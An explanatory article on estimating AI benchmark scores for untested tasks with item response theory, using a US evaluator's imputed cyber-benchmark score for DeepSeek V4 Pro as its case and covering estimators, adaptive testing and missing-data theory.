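# Imputing AI benchmark scores with item response theory when a model has been tested on only some of the tasks

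## What is an imputed benchmark score, and where has one been used?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to test AI models, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves. Because a full run can be expensive and runs sometimes fail for technical reasons, evaluators may have results for only some of the tasks. An imputed score estimates what the model would have scored on the whole set by combining those results with predictions for the tasks that weren't run. These predictions can come from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that use a test-taker's ability and a question's difficulty to predict whether the test-taker will answer correctly.

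The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an imputed score in May 2026. (The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) The score appeared in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) reported results on nine benchmarks in five domains. Only one, CTF-Archive-Diamond, tested cyber ability. It contains 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. The model typically has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. CAISI reported a score of 32% for V4 Pro on this benchmark, with the footnote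 "Imputed from a subset of samples via IRT."

The other three models on that row have no such footnote. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini also scored 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 46% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%. So the table shows V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini tied, although GPT-5.4 mini's figure comes from counting solved tasks and V4 Pro's depends on a statistical model.

Two months later the figure came back. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, sets V4 Pro's 32 beside new results, again with a footnote about imputation. The two documents together give these scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond:

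| Model | Score (%) | Error in the July report | How CAISI obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.5 | ± 2.7 | measured |
| Mythos Preview | 65.6 | ± 2.8 | measured |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.4 | ± 3.0 | measured |
| Opus 4.6 | 46 | not in the July table | measured |
| GLM-5.2 | 39.3 | ± 2.9 | measured |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32 | not in the July table | measured |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32 | none given | imputed |

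The errors in the July report are standard errors, which measure the typical size of an estimate's random error. For a model that attempts 285 tasks once each and solves 39.3% of them, the usual formula, the square root of p(1 − p)/n, gives 2.9 percentage points, which matches CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2. The other measured scores in that report also fit the formula, and each measured score corresponds to a whole number of solved tasks out of 285 (112 for GLM-5.2). The July report also gives V4 Pro scores on seven other benchmarks, all with errors. The imputed 32 is V4 Pro's only score without an error, and its only score without a decimal place.

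### From school examinations to language models

IRT came from education, where examiners often have to compare pupils who answered different questions, because the paper changes from year to year or because a computer chooses each pupil's next question based on the last answer. Raw percentages are then a poor guide, since 60% on a hard paper may take more knowledge than 75% on an easy one. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version of IRT in 1960, and the American psychometrician Frederic Lord and the statistician Allan Birnbaum developed more general versions in the 1950s and 1960s. These models place pupils and questions on the same scale, so examiners can compare pupils who had no question in common, provided enough overlapping results link their papers.

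Language model researchers adopted the method, with models in place of pupils. John Lalor and colleagues applied it to natural language processing in 2016. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, argued that AI evaluation should move from fixed tests to adaptive ones, which choose questions to suit each model, as some human exams already do. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies the method to eight safety benchmarks, with more than 5,000 questions and 192 models. Much of this work stems from dissatisfaction with the plain average. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, argues that average accuracy on a dataset reveals little about why a model succeeds or how its abilities carry over beyond the test.

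*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) points out that when evaluators save money by averaging over a subset of a benchmark, the score mixes up the model's ability with the difficulty of the questions in that subset. IRT separates the two, but only if someone has already estimated how difficult the questions are, which takes many results from other models.

### The response matrix and the IRT formulas

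Imputation starts from a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per task. A cell holds 1 if the model solved the task, 0 if it failed, and nothing if nobody ran the model on that task. For V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the matrix had 285 cells, and CAISI had filled some of them. Stanford AIMS Lab advises analysts to check the pattern of empty cells before choosing a statistical model, because standard IRT suits a full table, while a sparse one needs a method that explicitly handles missing results.

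IRT gives every row and every column a number. The number for a model is its ability, written θ (theta), and it summarises how likely the model is to solve tasks. The number for a task is its difficulty, written δ (delta). CAISI uses the simplest member of the family, the one-parameter logistic or 1PL model, also known as the Rasch model, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

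The probability of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, which the function σ converts to a number between 0 and 1. A task's difficulty is defined as the ability at which a model has an even chance of success. Both are measured in logits. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by e, about 2.7.

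In the 1PL model tasks differ in difficulty and in nothing else. The two-parameter or 2PL model gives each task a discrimination as well, written a, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

p = σ(a(θ − δ)).

A task with high discrimination works almost like a gate, in that models below its difficulty nearly always fail and models above it nearly always succeed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses the same formula, notes that the curve turns into a plain step as a grows without limit. With low discrimination, weak models solve the task fairly often and strong ones still miss it. Suppose that a model has an ability of 1 and faces three tasks. Its chances are:

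| Difficulty of the task | 1PL | 2PL with a = 0.5 | 2PL with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 88% | 73% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% | 2% |

Under the 1PL model, this test-taker should solve half of the three tasks on average. If the evaluator ran only the two easier ones, the expected average would be 69%, even though the test-taker's ability is the same. IRT can correct for this difference because it assigns a difficulty to the omitted task. Turning fitted values like these into a full score takes several more steps.

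A third version, 3PL, adds a floor to the probability of a correct answer, for tasks that a model can get right by guessing. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits all three versions to multilingual benchmarks and describes the floor as the chance that a minimally capable model answers correctly. Guessing can matter a good deal on multiple-choice questions, such as those in the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, but it should matter far less on capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to produce the flag itself.

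CAISI says it chose the 1PL model for its simplicity and strong predictive performance, but it publishes no figures for the latter. The model assumes that all tasks have equal discrimination, and there is evidence that this is too strict. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that a statistical test rejected the assumption on all eight safety benchmarks, and that the fitted discriminations differed by roughly a factor of ten. BIC, a criterion that penalises each extra parameter heavily, still favoured the 1PL model on seven of the eight, but the paper attributes this to the size of the penalty and does not treat it as support for equal discriminations. These fits used about 170 AI models per benchmark, whereas CAISI had 35 in all. Estimates of each task's discrimination would be unreliable with so few AI models, so the 1PL model may be the sensible choice for CAISI even if discrimination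 does vary between tasks.

### How CAISI fits the model and reports ability

For the May evaluation, CAISI assembled a matrix of 35 models and the tasks from 16 benchmarks, then found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. It weighted the five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Without these weights, a benchmark with many tasks, such as CTF-Archive-Diamond (285), would influence the fit far more than one with few, such as the mathematics benchmark OTIS-AIME-2025 (30).

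CAISI has some reason to call its approach "inspired by" IRT. The formulas above apply to tasks that a model either solves or fails, but PortBench, CAISI's own software benchmark, awards partial credit. Its score is the share of hidden test cases that the model's program passes, and CAISI does not explain how the formulas handle such scores. CTF-Archive-Diamond does not have this problem, because a model either solves a capture-the-flag challenge or fails it. Partial credit could still affect the imputed 32% if V4 Pro's ability was estimated from a fit that included PortBench.

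CAISI publishes abilities on a scale that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. The gap between a model's ability and a task's difficulty predicts how likely the model is to solve the task, much as the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. One logit equals about 174 points, so a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of solving a given task by ten. In May, CAISI described the same scale as a threefold increase in the odds for every 200 points; the exact factor is the square root of ten, about 3.2.

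On this scale CAISI put V4 Pro at 800 ± 28, GPT-5.4 mini at 749 ± 46, Opus 4.6 at 999 ± 27 and GPT-5.5 at 1260 ± 28. The ± figures are 95% intervals, whereas those in the July table of scores are single standard errors, which need to be roughly doubled for comparison. Opus 4.6's lead of 199 points over V4 Pro means it has about 3.1 times the odds of solving any one task. If V4 Pro has a 25% chance of solving a task, the statistical model predicts that Opus 4.6 has about a 50% chance. If V4 Pro has a 95% chance, the same lead raises it only to about 98%. A gap in Elo points therefore does not convert into a fixed gap in benchmark scores. The absolute ratings also have no meaning on their own, because adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. CAISI plots these ratings against release dates to estimate how far Chinese models trail American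 ones, and it estimated a lag of about eight months for V4 Pro.

### Missing tasks and missing benchmarks

A response matrix can have empty cells for two reasons, and the scores imputed for them deserve different degrees of trust. A model may have attempted only part of a benchmark, as V4 Pro had with CTF-Archive-Diamond. The imputation can then draw on its results on tasks of the same kind, from the same source, run under the same conditions. If the model has never attempted any task from the benchmark, the prediction has to come entirely from its results on other benchmarks, and it is only as good as the assumption that one ability determines performance on all of them.

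CAISI treats the two situations differently in its tables. In the July table, V4 Pro has a score of 32 for CTF-Archive-Diamond but "N/A" for ExploitBench, a test of building working software exploits. In the May table, only three of the four models have a score for the abstract-reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2. The missing score is evidently GPT-5.4 mini's, since CAISI mentions technical issues with that model's run. A fitted IRT model could have produced a number for each missing score, but CAISI didn't fill them in, which seems right.

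Missing benchmarks still affect the ability estimates. The clearest case is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because of how it was hosted, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. That benchmark has 41 tasks, all about exploit development, whereas the other models' ratings drew on more tasks from more areas of cyber work. The institutes therefore warn that Kimi K3's confidence interval is wider than the other models'. They did not impute a score for it on CTF-Archive-Diamond. In the May table, GPT-5.4 mini's interval is ± 46, compared with ± 27 or 28 for the other models. This may have a similar cause, but CAISI does not explain it.

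### What CAISI does not report about the 32%

Neither document gives the number of CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks that V4 Pro attempted. Imputation would have filled in only a small part of the results if V4 Pro attempted 250 of the 285 tasks, but the 32% score would be mostly a forecast if it attempted 30. The May evaluation's cost comparison covers only tasks that both V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini solved. CAISI left two of its nine benchmarks out of that comparison but included CTF-Archive-Diamond, which shows only that V4 Pro solved at least one of the tasks it attempted.

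CAISI also gives no reason for the gap. It had set a budget of one million weighted tokens (units of text, with the model's output counting most) for each of these agentic tasks and ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented, so cost, time or a technical fault are all plausible explanations. The gap matters more if tasks were dropped because the model ran long on them, since those tasks, unlike tasks dropped at random, are probably not a fair sample of the rest.

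CAISI also doesn't say which fit supplied V4 Pro's ability estimate. The May evaluation describes a single fit across all five domains. The July report describes two, one for overall capability and one for cyber capability alone, and CAISI could also have fitted the 285 challenges by themselves. The choice might matter for V4 Pro because its results are uneven. It scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on each of the three mathematics benchmarks but 34 points below it on PortBench. The mathematics scores are so close to 100% that they hide differences in ability, so they make V4 Pro look somewhat closer to GPT-5.5 than it is. If strength in mathematics raised the overall ability estimate, a prediction from that estimate would overstate V4 Pro's performance on cyber tasks.

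In May CAISI said it would publish a more detailed account of its method "in the near future". The appendix to the July report gives part of that account. It states that the fit for overall capability used 15 benchmarks and 35 models, lists the older benchmarks used in the fits alongside the current ones, and explains how CAISI drew its trend lines, but it does not describe the imputation. For details of the method, UK AISI and CAISI refer readers to earlier reports. A related NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommends explicit statistical models for benchmark results, including estimates of how difficult each item is. It appeared in February, before the V4 Pro evaluation, so it cannot be the account that CAISI promised.

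## How is the missing part of a score calculated?

Other researchers have published the usual procedure for imputing a score. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) gives a version of it for CAISI's choice, the 1PL model. There are four steps:

1. Calibrate the tasks, which means estimating their difficulties from the results of models that evaluators have already tested.
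2. Estimate the new model's ability from the tasks it attempted.
3. From that ability and the difficulties, predict the model's chance of solving each task it did not attempt.
4. Add the number of tasks it solved to the sum of the predicted chances, and divide by the number of tasks in the benchmark.

Suppose a benchmark has 285 tasks, as many as CTF-Archive-Diamond, split into three groups of 95 with difficulties of −1, 1 and 3. A new model has attempted 40 tasks from the easiest group, 20 from the middle group and none from the hardest. It solved 35 of the 60.

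### Calibrating the tasks

Calibration starts with only a record of which models solved which tasks, so both the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties must be estimated. One way is to start with rough abilities, find the difficulties that best fit the results, re-estimate the abilities from those difficulties, and repeat until the estimates stabilize. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) fit their IRT model this way in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* instead uses marginal maximum likelihood, which treats the models' abilities as draws from a bell curve and averages over that curve while estimating the tasks' parameters.

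Both methods work poorly when there are many tasks and few models, as is usual in AI. If every strong model solves a task and every weak one fails it, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. If no model solves it, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. Analysts therefore add priors, which are assumptions made before seeing the results about which values are plausible. These pull extreme estimates back. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports a test of how much priors matter. The researchers split their models into two halves, fitted a 2PL model to each, and tracked the 25 tasks with the highest discrimination in the first half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, those tasks kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half without priors, and 68% with them. CAISI's 1PL model doesn't estimate discrimination, but the best-fitting difficulty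 can still be infinite.

A prior gives unsolved tasks a finite difficulty, but *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) points out that they all effectively end up with the same maximum difficulty. If the new model is stronger than every model in the calibration set, the predictions for those tasks will depend more on the prior than on any result.

### Estimating the new model's ability

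Once the difficulties are fixed, the only unknown is the new model's θ. For any candidate value, the IRT formula gives a chance of success on each task, and so a probability for the exact pattern of successes and failures that the evaluator saw. That probability, as a function of θ, is the likelihood:

L(θ) = ∏ p_j^(y_j) · (1 − p_j)^(1 − y_j), where p_j = σ(θ − δ_j).

The product runs over the tasks the model attempted, and y_j is 1 if it solved task j and 0 if it failed. The estimate, θ̂, is the value that makes L(θ) largest. Tasks the model did not attempt contribute no factor to the product, so this step requires no guess about them. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* that with fixed difficulties the problem reduces to a simple logistic regression, which a computer solves almost instantly.

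In the 1PL model the answer has a plain meaning. Setting the slope of log L(θ) to zero gives

Σ y_j = Σ σ(θ − δ_j), with both sums over the attempted tasks,

so θ̂ is the ability at which the predicted number of successes equals the actual number. In the example the equation is 40σ(θ + 1) + 20σ(θ − 1) = 35. At θ = 0 the left side comes to 34.6, and at θ = 0.03 it reaches 35. The estimate is close enough to 0 to use 0 from here on.

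This calculation uses only the total of 35 solved tasks. A model that solved 35 easy tasks and one that solved 20 easy and 15 middling ones would get the same θ̂ if both had attempted the same 60. Under 2PL, θ̂ also depends on which tasks a model solved, because 2PL multiplies each task's term by its discrimination.

If the new model had solved all 60 tasks, the likelihood would keep rising with θ and there would be no finite estimate. A prior helps here too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* combines the likelihood with a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and uses the peak of the result as the estimate. In the example, the prior would move θ̂ by less than 0.01. It would pull the estimate towards 0 much more strongly if the model were far from average and had been tested on only a handful of tasks.

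The evaluator also has to decide which results go into θ̂. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, recommend using results from many benchmarks, because a larger sample pins the ability down more precisely. Hofmann and colleagues tried a single fit across six benchmarks and got worse results than from a separate fit for each. Liao and colleagues offer a compromise. They split a model's ability on a given benchmark into a general part and an offset for that benchmark:

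θ (on benchmark m) = ψ + d_m.

Each offset is the difference between a model's ability on one benchmark and its general ability. A prior pulls the offsets towards zero, so a model with few results on a benchmark gets an ability there close to its general one. With more results, the offset can move further from zero. For a model as uneven across benchmarks as V4 Pro, this looks safer than using a single ability for all of them. CAISI doesn't mention such offsets in its description of its method.

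### From ability to a full score

The third and fourth steps fit in one formula. With N tasks in the benchmark, the imputed score is

S = (1/N) · [ Σ y_j (attempted tasks) + Σ σ(θ̂ − δ_j) (the other tasks) ].

Maia Polo and colleagues call this estimator p-IRT, short for performance-IRT, though their version uses several abilities per model where the formula above uses one. For the example it works out as follows:

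| Group | Attempted | Not attempted | Predicted chance of success | Expected successes among tasks not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = −1 | 40 | 55 | 73% | 40.2 |
| δ = 1 | 20 | 75 | 27% | 20.2 |
| δ = 3 | 0 | 95 | 5% | 4.5 |
| All | 60 | 225 | | 64.9 |

The 35 actual successes and the 64.9 expected ones add up to 99.9 out of 285, which gives a score of 35%. Nearly two thirds of those successes are predicted.

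The formula adds up the chances of success without rounding each one to a success or a failure. Rounding would count all 55 easy tasks as solved and the other 170 as failed, giving a score of 32%. This would be wrong because a model with a 5% chance on each of the 95 tasks in the hardest group will probably solve a few of them.

Some researchers, including Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, compute the whole score from θ̂, including the part already observed. In the example, this again gives 35%, because a model with an ability of 0 should solve 34.9% of the full benchmark. The two approaches can give different scores when the new model's results don't fit the IRT curve well. If the model had attempted 250 of the 285 tasks, it would be odd to replace those known results with predictions, and p-IRT avoids this by predicting only the missing results.

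*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a third method, a smooth curve that converts a model's ability and its score on a short test into a full-benchmark score. Fitting the curve to the calibration models' data means it can correct for some systematic errors in the IRT formula, but this requires calibration models with complete results.

### Why the simpler calculations give 58% and 12%

An evaluator who ignored the missing tasks would report 35 out of 60, or 58%. That would be a fair estimate if the 60 tasks were a random sample of the benchmark, but two thirds of them come from the easiest group, which makes up only one third of the benchmark, and none come from the hardest.

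An evaluator who counted the missing tasks as failures would report 35 out of 285, or 12%. This assumes that the model would fail all 225 missing tasks, including 55 of a kind that it should solve about three times in four. The 12% is therefore the lowest score the model could have got, and the highest, if it had solved every missing task, is 91%. From the results alone, we know only that the score is between 12% and 91%. The estimate of 35% also depends on the estimated difficulties and the IRT formula.

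How much a plain average misleads depends on how much the tasks differ and which systems attempted which tasks. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products facing six types of attack, with a third of the combinations missing. One weak product faced only easy attacks, while the best faced mostly hard ones. Ranking the products by plain average gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order and put the third-best product first. A 2PL model recovered the true order, but Kang had also generated the results from a 2PL model, so the fitted model was guaranteed to have the right form. The simulation confirms that the correction works when the IRT model is true, which nobody can assume for real AI systems.

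Missing results are sometimes counted as failures by accident, and even a small share of them can swap two close results. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) ran a reasoning benchmark of 820 problems. Models with large thinking budgets sometimes returned empty or truncated answers, which the researchers attributed to infrastructure faults. At GPT-5.4's highest setting, this affected 2.3% of attempts. Scoring those attempts as zero put the highest setting below the next one down, and treating them as missing reversed the order.

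### Mixing the estimate with a sample average

The p-IRT estimate has a weakness that more data does not cure. If the IRT model describes the tasks badly, the predicted chances are off, and they stay off however precisely the evaluator knows θ. A plain average over a random sample has the opposite problem, since it is right on average but can miss badly when the sample is small. Maia Polo and colleagues combine the two in an estimator called gp-IRT, or generalised p-IRT:

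gp-IRT = λ · (sample average) + (1 − λ) · (p-IRT), with λ between 0 and 1.

The sample average can give some tasks more weight than others. In one version, researchers group tasks with similar IRT parameters into clusters, test the model on one task from each cluster, and weight each result by the number of tasks in its cluster.

To choose λ, they treat the sample average as having no bias and p-IRT as having no random error. Let σ² be the variance of results from task to task, n the number of tasks in the sample and b the bias of p-IRT. The expected squared error of the mixture is then

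λ² · σ²/n + (1 − λ)² · b²,

and it is smallest when

λ = b² / (σ²/n + b²).

As the model attempts more tasks, σ²/n shrinks and the sample average gets more weight. A large bias b also increases that weight.

Estimating σ² is easy because there are plenty of results from the calibration models. To estimate b, Maia Polo and colleagues split the calibration models into two sets and fit an IRT model to the first. They use half the tasks to estimate the abilities of the models in the second set, then predict those models' scores on the other half. Their estimate of b is the average absolute difference between the predicted and true scores.

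If σ² is 0.23 and the rehearsal gives a b of three percentage points, λ is 0.19 with 60 tasks and 0.48 with 240. In the invented example, though, the mixture makes the estimate worse. Adding 19% of 58% to 81% of 35% gives 39%, which is too high because the 58% is an average over mostly easy tasks. The rule for λ assumes that the sample is random or representative and that θ̂ is precise, but an estimate from 60 tasks also has random error. An evaluator who has inherited an uneven set of results, as CAISI may have done with V4 Pro, would probably do better with p-IRT alone.

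### Choosing each task for what it tells about ability

So far the set of attempted tasks has been a given. An evaluator who hasn't started yet can choose it, and IRT offers a rule for doing so. In the 2PL model, the information that a task provides about a model with ability θ is

I_j(θ) = a_j² · p_j · (1 − p_j).

The term p(1 − p) is largest when the model has an even chance of solving the task, which happens when the task's difficulty equals the model's ability. A task that the model is nearly certain to solve or fail gives little information about its ability. The information also grows with the square of the task's discrimination.

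Hofmann and colleagues built an adaptive test on this rule, called Fluid Benchmarking. After each result, they re-estimate the model's ability and run the remaining task that gives the most information at that ability, repeating until the budget runs out. The next task is harder after a success and easier after a failure. They calibrated the tasks on 102 models and applied the method to language models during training, when evaluators want to test the same model repeatedly as it improves. The selected tasks were very easy early in training and became harder later.

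They also separated the effect of IRT scoring from the effect of choosing tasks adaptively. With 50 random tasks, switching from plain accuracy to an IRT ability made results on one benchmark better predict a model's rank on a related one, and reduced the fluctuation in scores from one training checkpoint to the next by about a sixth. Adaptive choice then cut the remaining fluctuation by more than half. It also avoided faulty questions, which the selection rule passes over because they tend to have low discrimination. In a 100-question test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, random selection included a mislabelled question about three times in four, and adaptive selection about once in a hundred.

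Li and colleagues use a similar loop with two changes. They pick each task at random from the five most informative, so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on one type of task. They also stop when the standard error of θ̂ falls below a target, with a minimum of 30 tasks and a maximum of 500, so the number of tasks varies from model to model. When Hofmann and colleagues tried a similar stopping rule, one model needed about 20 tasks early in training and more than 80 midway through.

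The plain average can't serve as a fallback when tasks are selected adaptively. The procedure keeps choosing tasks near a model's own level, so strong and weak models alike will solve roughly half of them, and the percentage solved barely distinguishes them. Fluid Benchmarking reports only the ability estimate, θ̂, which has to be converted with one of the methods above to get a percentage for the full benchmark.

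The rule is also better for estimating ability than for estimating the score. In the invented example, at θ = 0, a task from the easiest or the middle group provides information of 0.197, and a task from the hardest group provides 0.045. An evaluator who only wanted to estimate θ would lose little by skipping the hardest group. But that group makes up a third of the benchmark, and if the model attempts none of it, the results can't show whether the predicted 5% is wrong.

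### Scores between success and failure

This calculation assumes that each task ends in success or failure, so the likelihood above does not allow for partial credit of the kind CAISI gives on PortBench.

The quickest fix is to count scores above a cutoff as successes and scores below it as failures. Maia Polo and colleagues set the cutoff so that the number of successes roughly matches the total of the original scores. This mostly preserves the benchmark average but erases differences between models whose scores fall on the same side of the cutoff.

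Liao and colleagues keep the original scores. Their framework, LEGO-IRT, converts each score Y to its logit, log(Y/(1 − Y)), and assumes that the result follows a bell curve around a value that rises with ability:

logit(Y) ~ Normal(a(θ − δ), s²).

(They write the centre, a(θ − δ), as aθ − b, where b = aδ.) The spread s measures how noisy scores on the task are. They tested the framework with 70 models on five benchmarks, two of which, for summarising and translation, have continuous scores.

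A score of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite logit, and a program that passes all its tests, or none, is common enough. Patel and colleagues, whose model has the same shape, first squeeze every score slightly towards the middle, so that 0 becomes 0.001 and 1 becomes 0.999. The calculation then works, and it even yields a direct formula for ability. Leaving out their correction for strict and lenient AI judges, it is

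θ̂ = Σ a_j (logit(Y_j) + a_j δ_j) / Σ a_j², summed over the tasks that have a score.

However, the size of the squeeze affects how far a perfect score moves the logit. With these values, going from 90% to 100% on a task moves it about twice as far as going from 50% to 90%.

Converting the centre of the bell curve back into a score gives the median score on the task, but the benchmark average should be calculated from the mean. If the centre is 2 and the spread is also 2, the median is 88% but the mean is about 77%. Filling empty cells with medians would therefore overstate strong models' scores and understate weak models' scores.

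Takayama and Shimizu avoid both difficulties by keeping the pass/fail likelihood and letting y take any value from 0 to 1. Each attempted task contributes

y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

to the quantity that the fit maximises, so a score of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a success and three tenths of a failure. Scores of 0 and 1 need no special treatment, and p is directly the expected score, which means that the p-IRT formula carries over unchanged. The method requires the IRT curve to give the right average score for each ability, but it makes no assumption about how scores scatter around that average.

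Their own fractional scores are the probabilities that models assigned to the correct answers on MMLU questions, rather than partial credit on a program. They combined these with pass/fail results from a second leaderboard. For the 22 models that appeared on both, the pass/fail results tended to give higher ability estimates. Converting the probabilities to pass or fail, based on each model's most probable answer, closed much of the gap in average scores. So if models are scored in different formats on the same tasks, the format alone can shift their estimated abilities. CAISI's fit should avoid this problem as long as it scored every model on PortBench the same way.

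## Does it matter why some tasks were not run?

The likelihood used to compute θ̂ leaves out every task the model didn't attempt. This is valid only if the gaps carry no information about how the model would have done. Suppose one evaluator picks 60 of 285 tasks in advance, while another starts all 285 and loses 225 to timeouts. Both could have identical response matrices, and IRT would then give them the same imputed score, which could be far too high for the second evaluator.

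### Rubin's three cases

The American statistician Donald Rubin worked out in *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) when an analysis can leave out the reason for the gaps. Statisticians now distinguish three cases:

- Missing completely at random: the chance that a cell is empty has nothing to do with the task or with any result. An evaluator who draws 60 tasks by lot creates gaps of this kind.
- Missing at random: the chance that a cell is empty may depend on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the task's difficulty or the model's results on other tasks. Given those, it doesn't depend on the missing result. The name is unfortunate, because a gap can be entirely deliberate and still qualify.
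- Missing not at random: even given everything on record, the chance that a cell is empty depends on the result that would have been in it.

Write Y_obs for the recorded results, Y_mis for the missing ones and R for the pattern of filled and empty cells. The probability of everything the evaluator sees, including the pattern, is

P(Y_obs, R | θ) = Σ P(Y_obs, Y_mis | θ) · P(R | Y_obs, Y_mis),

where the sum runs over every possible set of missing results. If the results are missing at random, the last factor doesn't depend on Y_mis and comes out of the sum:

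P(Y_obs, R | θ) = P(R | Y_obs) · P(Y_obs | θ).

The first factor on the right doesn't contain θ, so the ability that maximises the whole expression also maximises the ordinary likelihood. The evaluator can therefore ignore R, and missingness of this kind is called ignorable. The argument also requires that the missingness pattern not depend directly on θ, a condition that often fails in exams.

In *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, Mislevy and Wu (1996) applied Rubin's concepts to adaptive tests, time limits, omitted answers and questions that pupils choose. A time limit does no harm if pupils' speed is unrelated to their ability. If weaker pupils are slower, the number of questions they never reach is evidence about their ability. Mislevy and Wu had found in *Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing* (1988) that, in that case, ignoring unreached questions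 slightly biases the estimated properties of the questions.

Omitted answers are harder to handle, because a pupil who reads a question and skips it often knows they can't answer it. Ignoring the gap then overestimates the pupil's ability, as *Response Time-Based Treatment of Omitted Responses* describes. But Lord (1973), in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters When There Are Omitted Responses*, rejected marking omitted questions wrong, because on a multiple-choice question the pupil could at least have guessed. One convention in large assessments gives an omitted multiple-choice question the credit that a blind guess would earn on average, and treats unreached questions as if nobody had asked them. A more ambitious method, by Holman and Glas, treats the tendency to omit questions as a second trait and estimates it together with ability, as *Performance of Missing Data Approaches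 Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions* explains. Evaluators could try the same with timeouts, though they would need gaps from many models to learn how the two traits are related.

### Why an uneven choice of tasks can be harmless

In the invented example, the model attempted mostly easy tasks and none from the hardest group. If the evaluator chose the tasks by difficulty, the other results are missing at random and the estimate of 35% needs no correction for the gaps. Adaptive tests such as Fluid Benchmarking need no correction either, because they choose tasks based on the model's earlier results, which are all in the response matrix. This no longer holds if an evaluator reruns only the failed tasks and keeps the better result, because the matrix then depends on results it no longer contains.

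Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn, in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, distinguish selection based on earlier answers from selection based on something outside the test, such as a pupil's level of education. For AI models, the outside variable is often the release date. *Data*, a chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding problems. Its matrix of 72 models and 1,055 problems is 88.8% full because older models attempted only the first 713 or 880 problems. The chapter says that these results are not missing at random. That seems too strong in Rubin's sense, since the gaps follow from publicly known dates. The analysis still has to include those dates, because newer models tend to be more capable. A calibration that assumes all abilities come from one normal distribution would pull the estimates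 for older models up and those for newer models down. This bias is probably small, because the assumed distribution has little influence when each model has hundreds of results.

Plain averages don't have this protection. In Kang's simulation of security products, for example, their correlation with the true order was 0.81. Kang also ran a larger set of simulations with ten systems and ten tasks, varying the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the spread of difficulties from 0.5 to 5 logits. The correlation for plain averages fell as low as 0.24 when the gaps depended on difficulty, but never below 0.77 when the gaps were random. The correlation for the 2PL estimates stayed at 0.993 or higher.

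The accuracy of plain averages didn't depend on coverage alone. Kang's simulated self-driving systems had 60% coverage, less than the security products' 67%, but plain averages still gave a correlation of 0.92. The driving conditions differed less in difficulty than the attacks did.

As with the security products, Kang generated all these results from a 2PL model, which favours IRT. The gaps favoured it too, because Kang set them before generating any results, so no gap could depend on the result it hid. Each filled cell also held at least 100 trials, whereas an evaluator may run a benchmark task only once. The correlations above 0.99 therefore show that IRT can correct for an uneven choice of tasks under these favourable conditions, but not whether it can correct for gaps caused by timeouts or refusals.

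### Common causes of gaps in AI tests

Rubin's rule can be applied to the usual reasons why an evaluator has no result:

| Cause | What decides which cells are empty | Ignorable? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample to save money | Chance | Yes |
| Choice by known difficulty or earlier results | Information on record | Yes |
| Access withdrawn midway | The order in which the tasks ran | Usually |
| Timeout or server error during a long run | How long the model worked | Often not |
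| Full context window (the limit on how much text a model can handle at once) | How much text the run produced | Often not |
| Refusal | The request and the model's safety training | Doubtful |
| Broken test environment | A software fault | Usually |

When a company withdraws access halfway through a test, the remaining tasks are a random sample if the evaluator ran them in random order. If the evaluator started with the easy tasks, the remaining ones are hard, but IRT can account for that. The reason for the withdrawal matters only if the company withdrew access because of what the results were starting to show.

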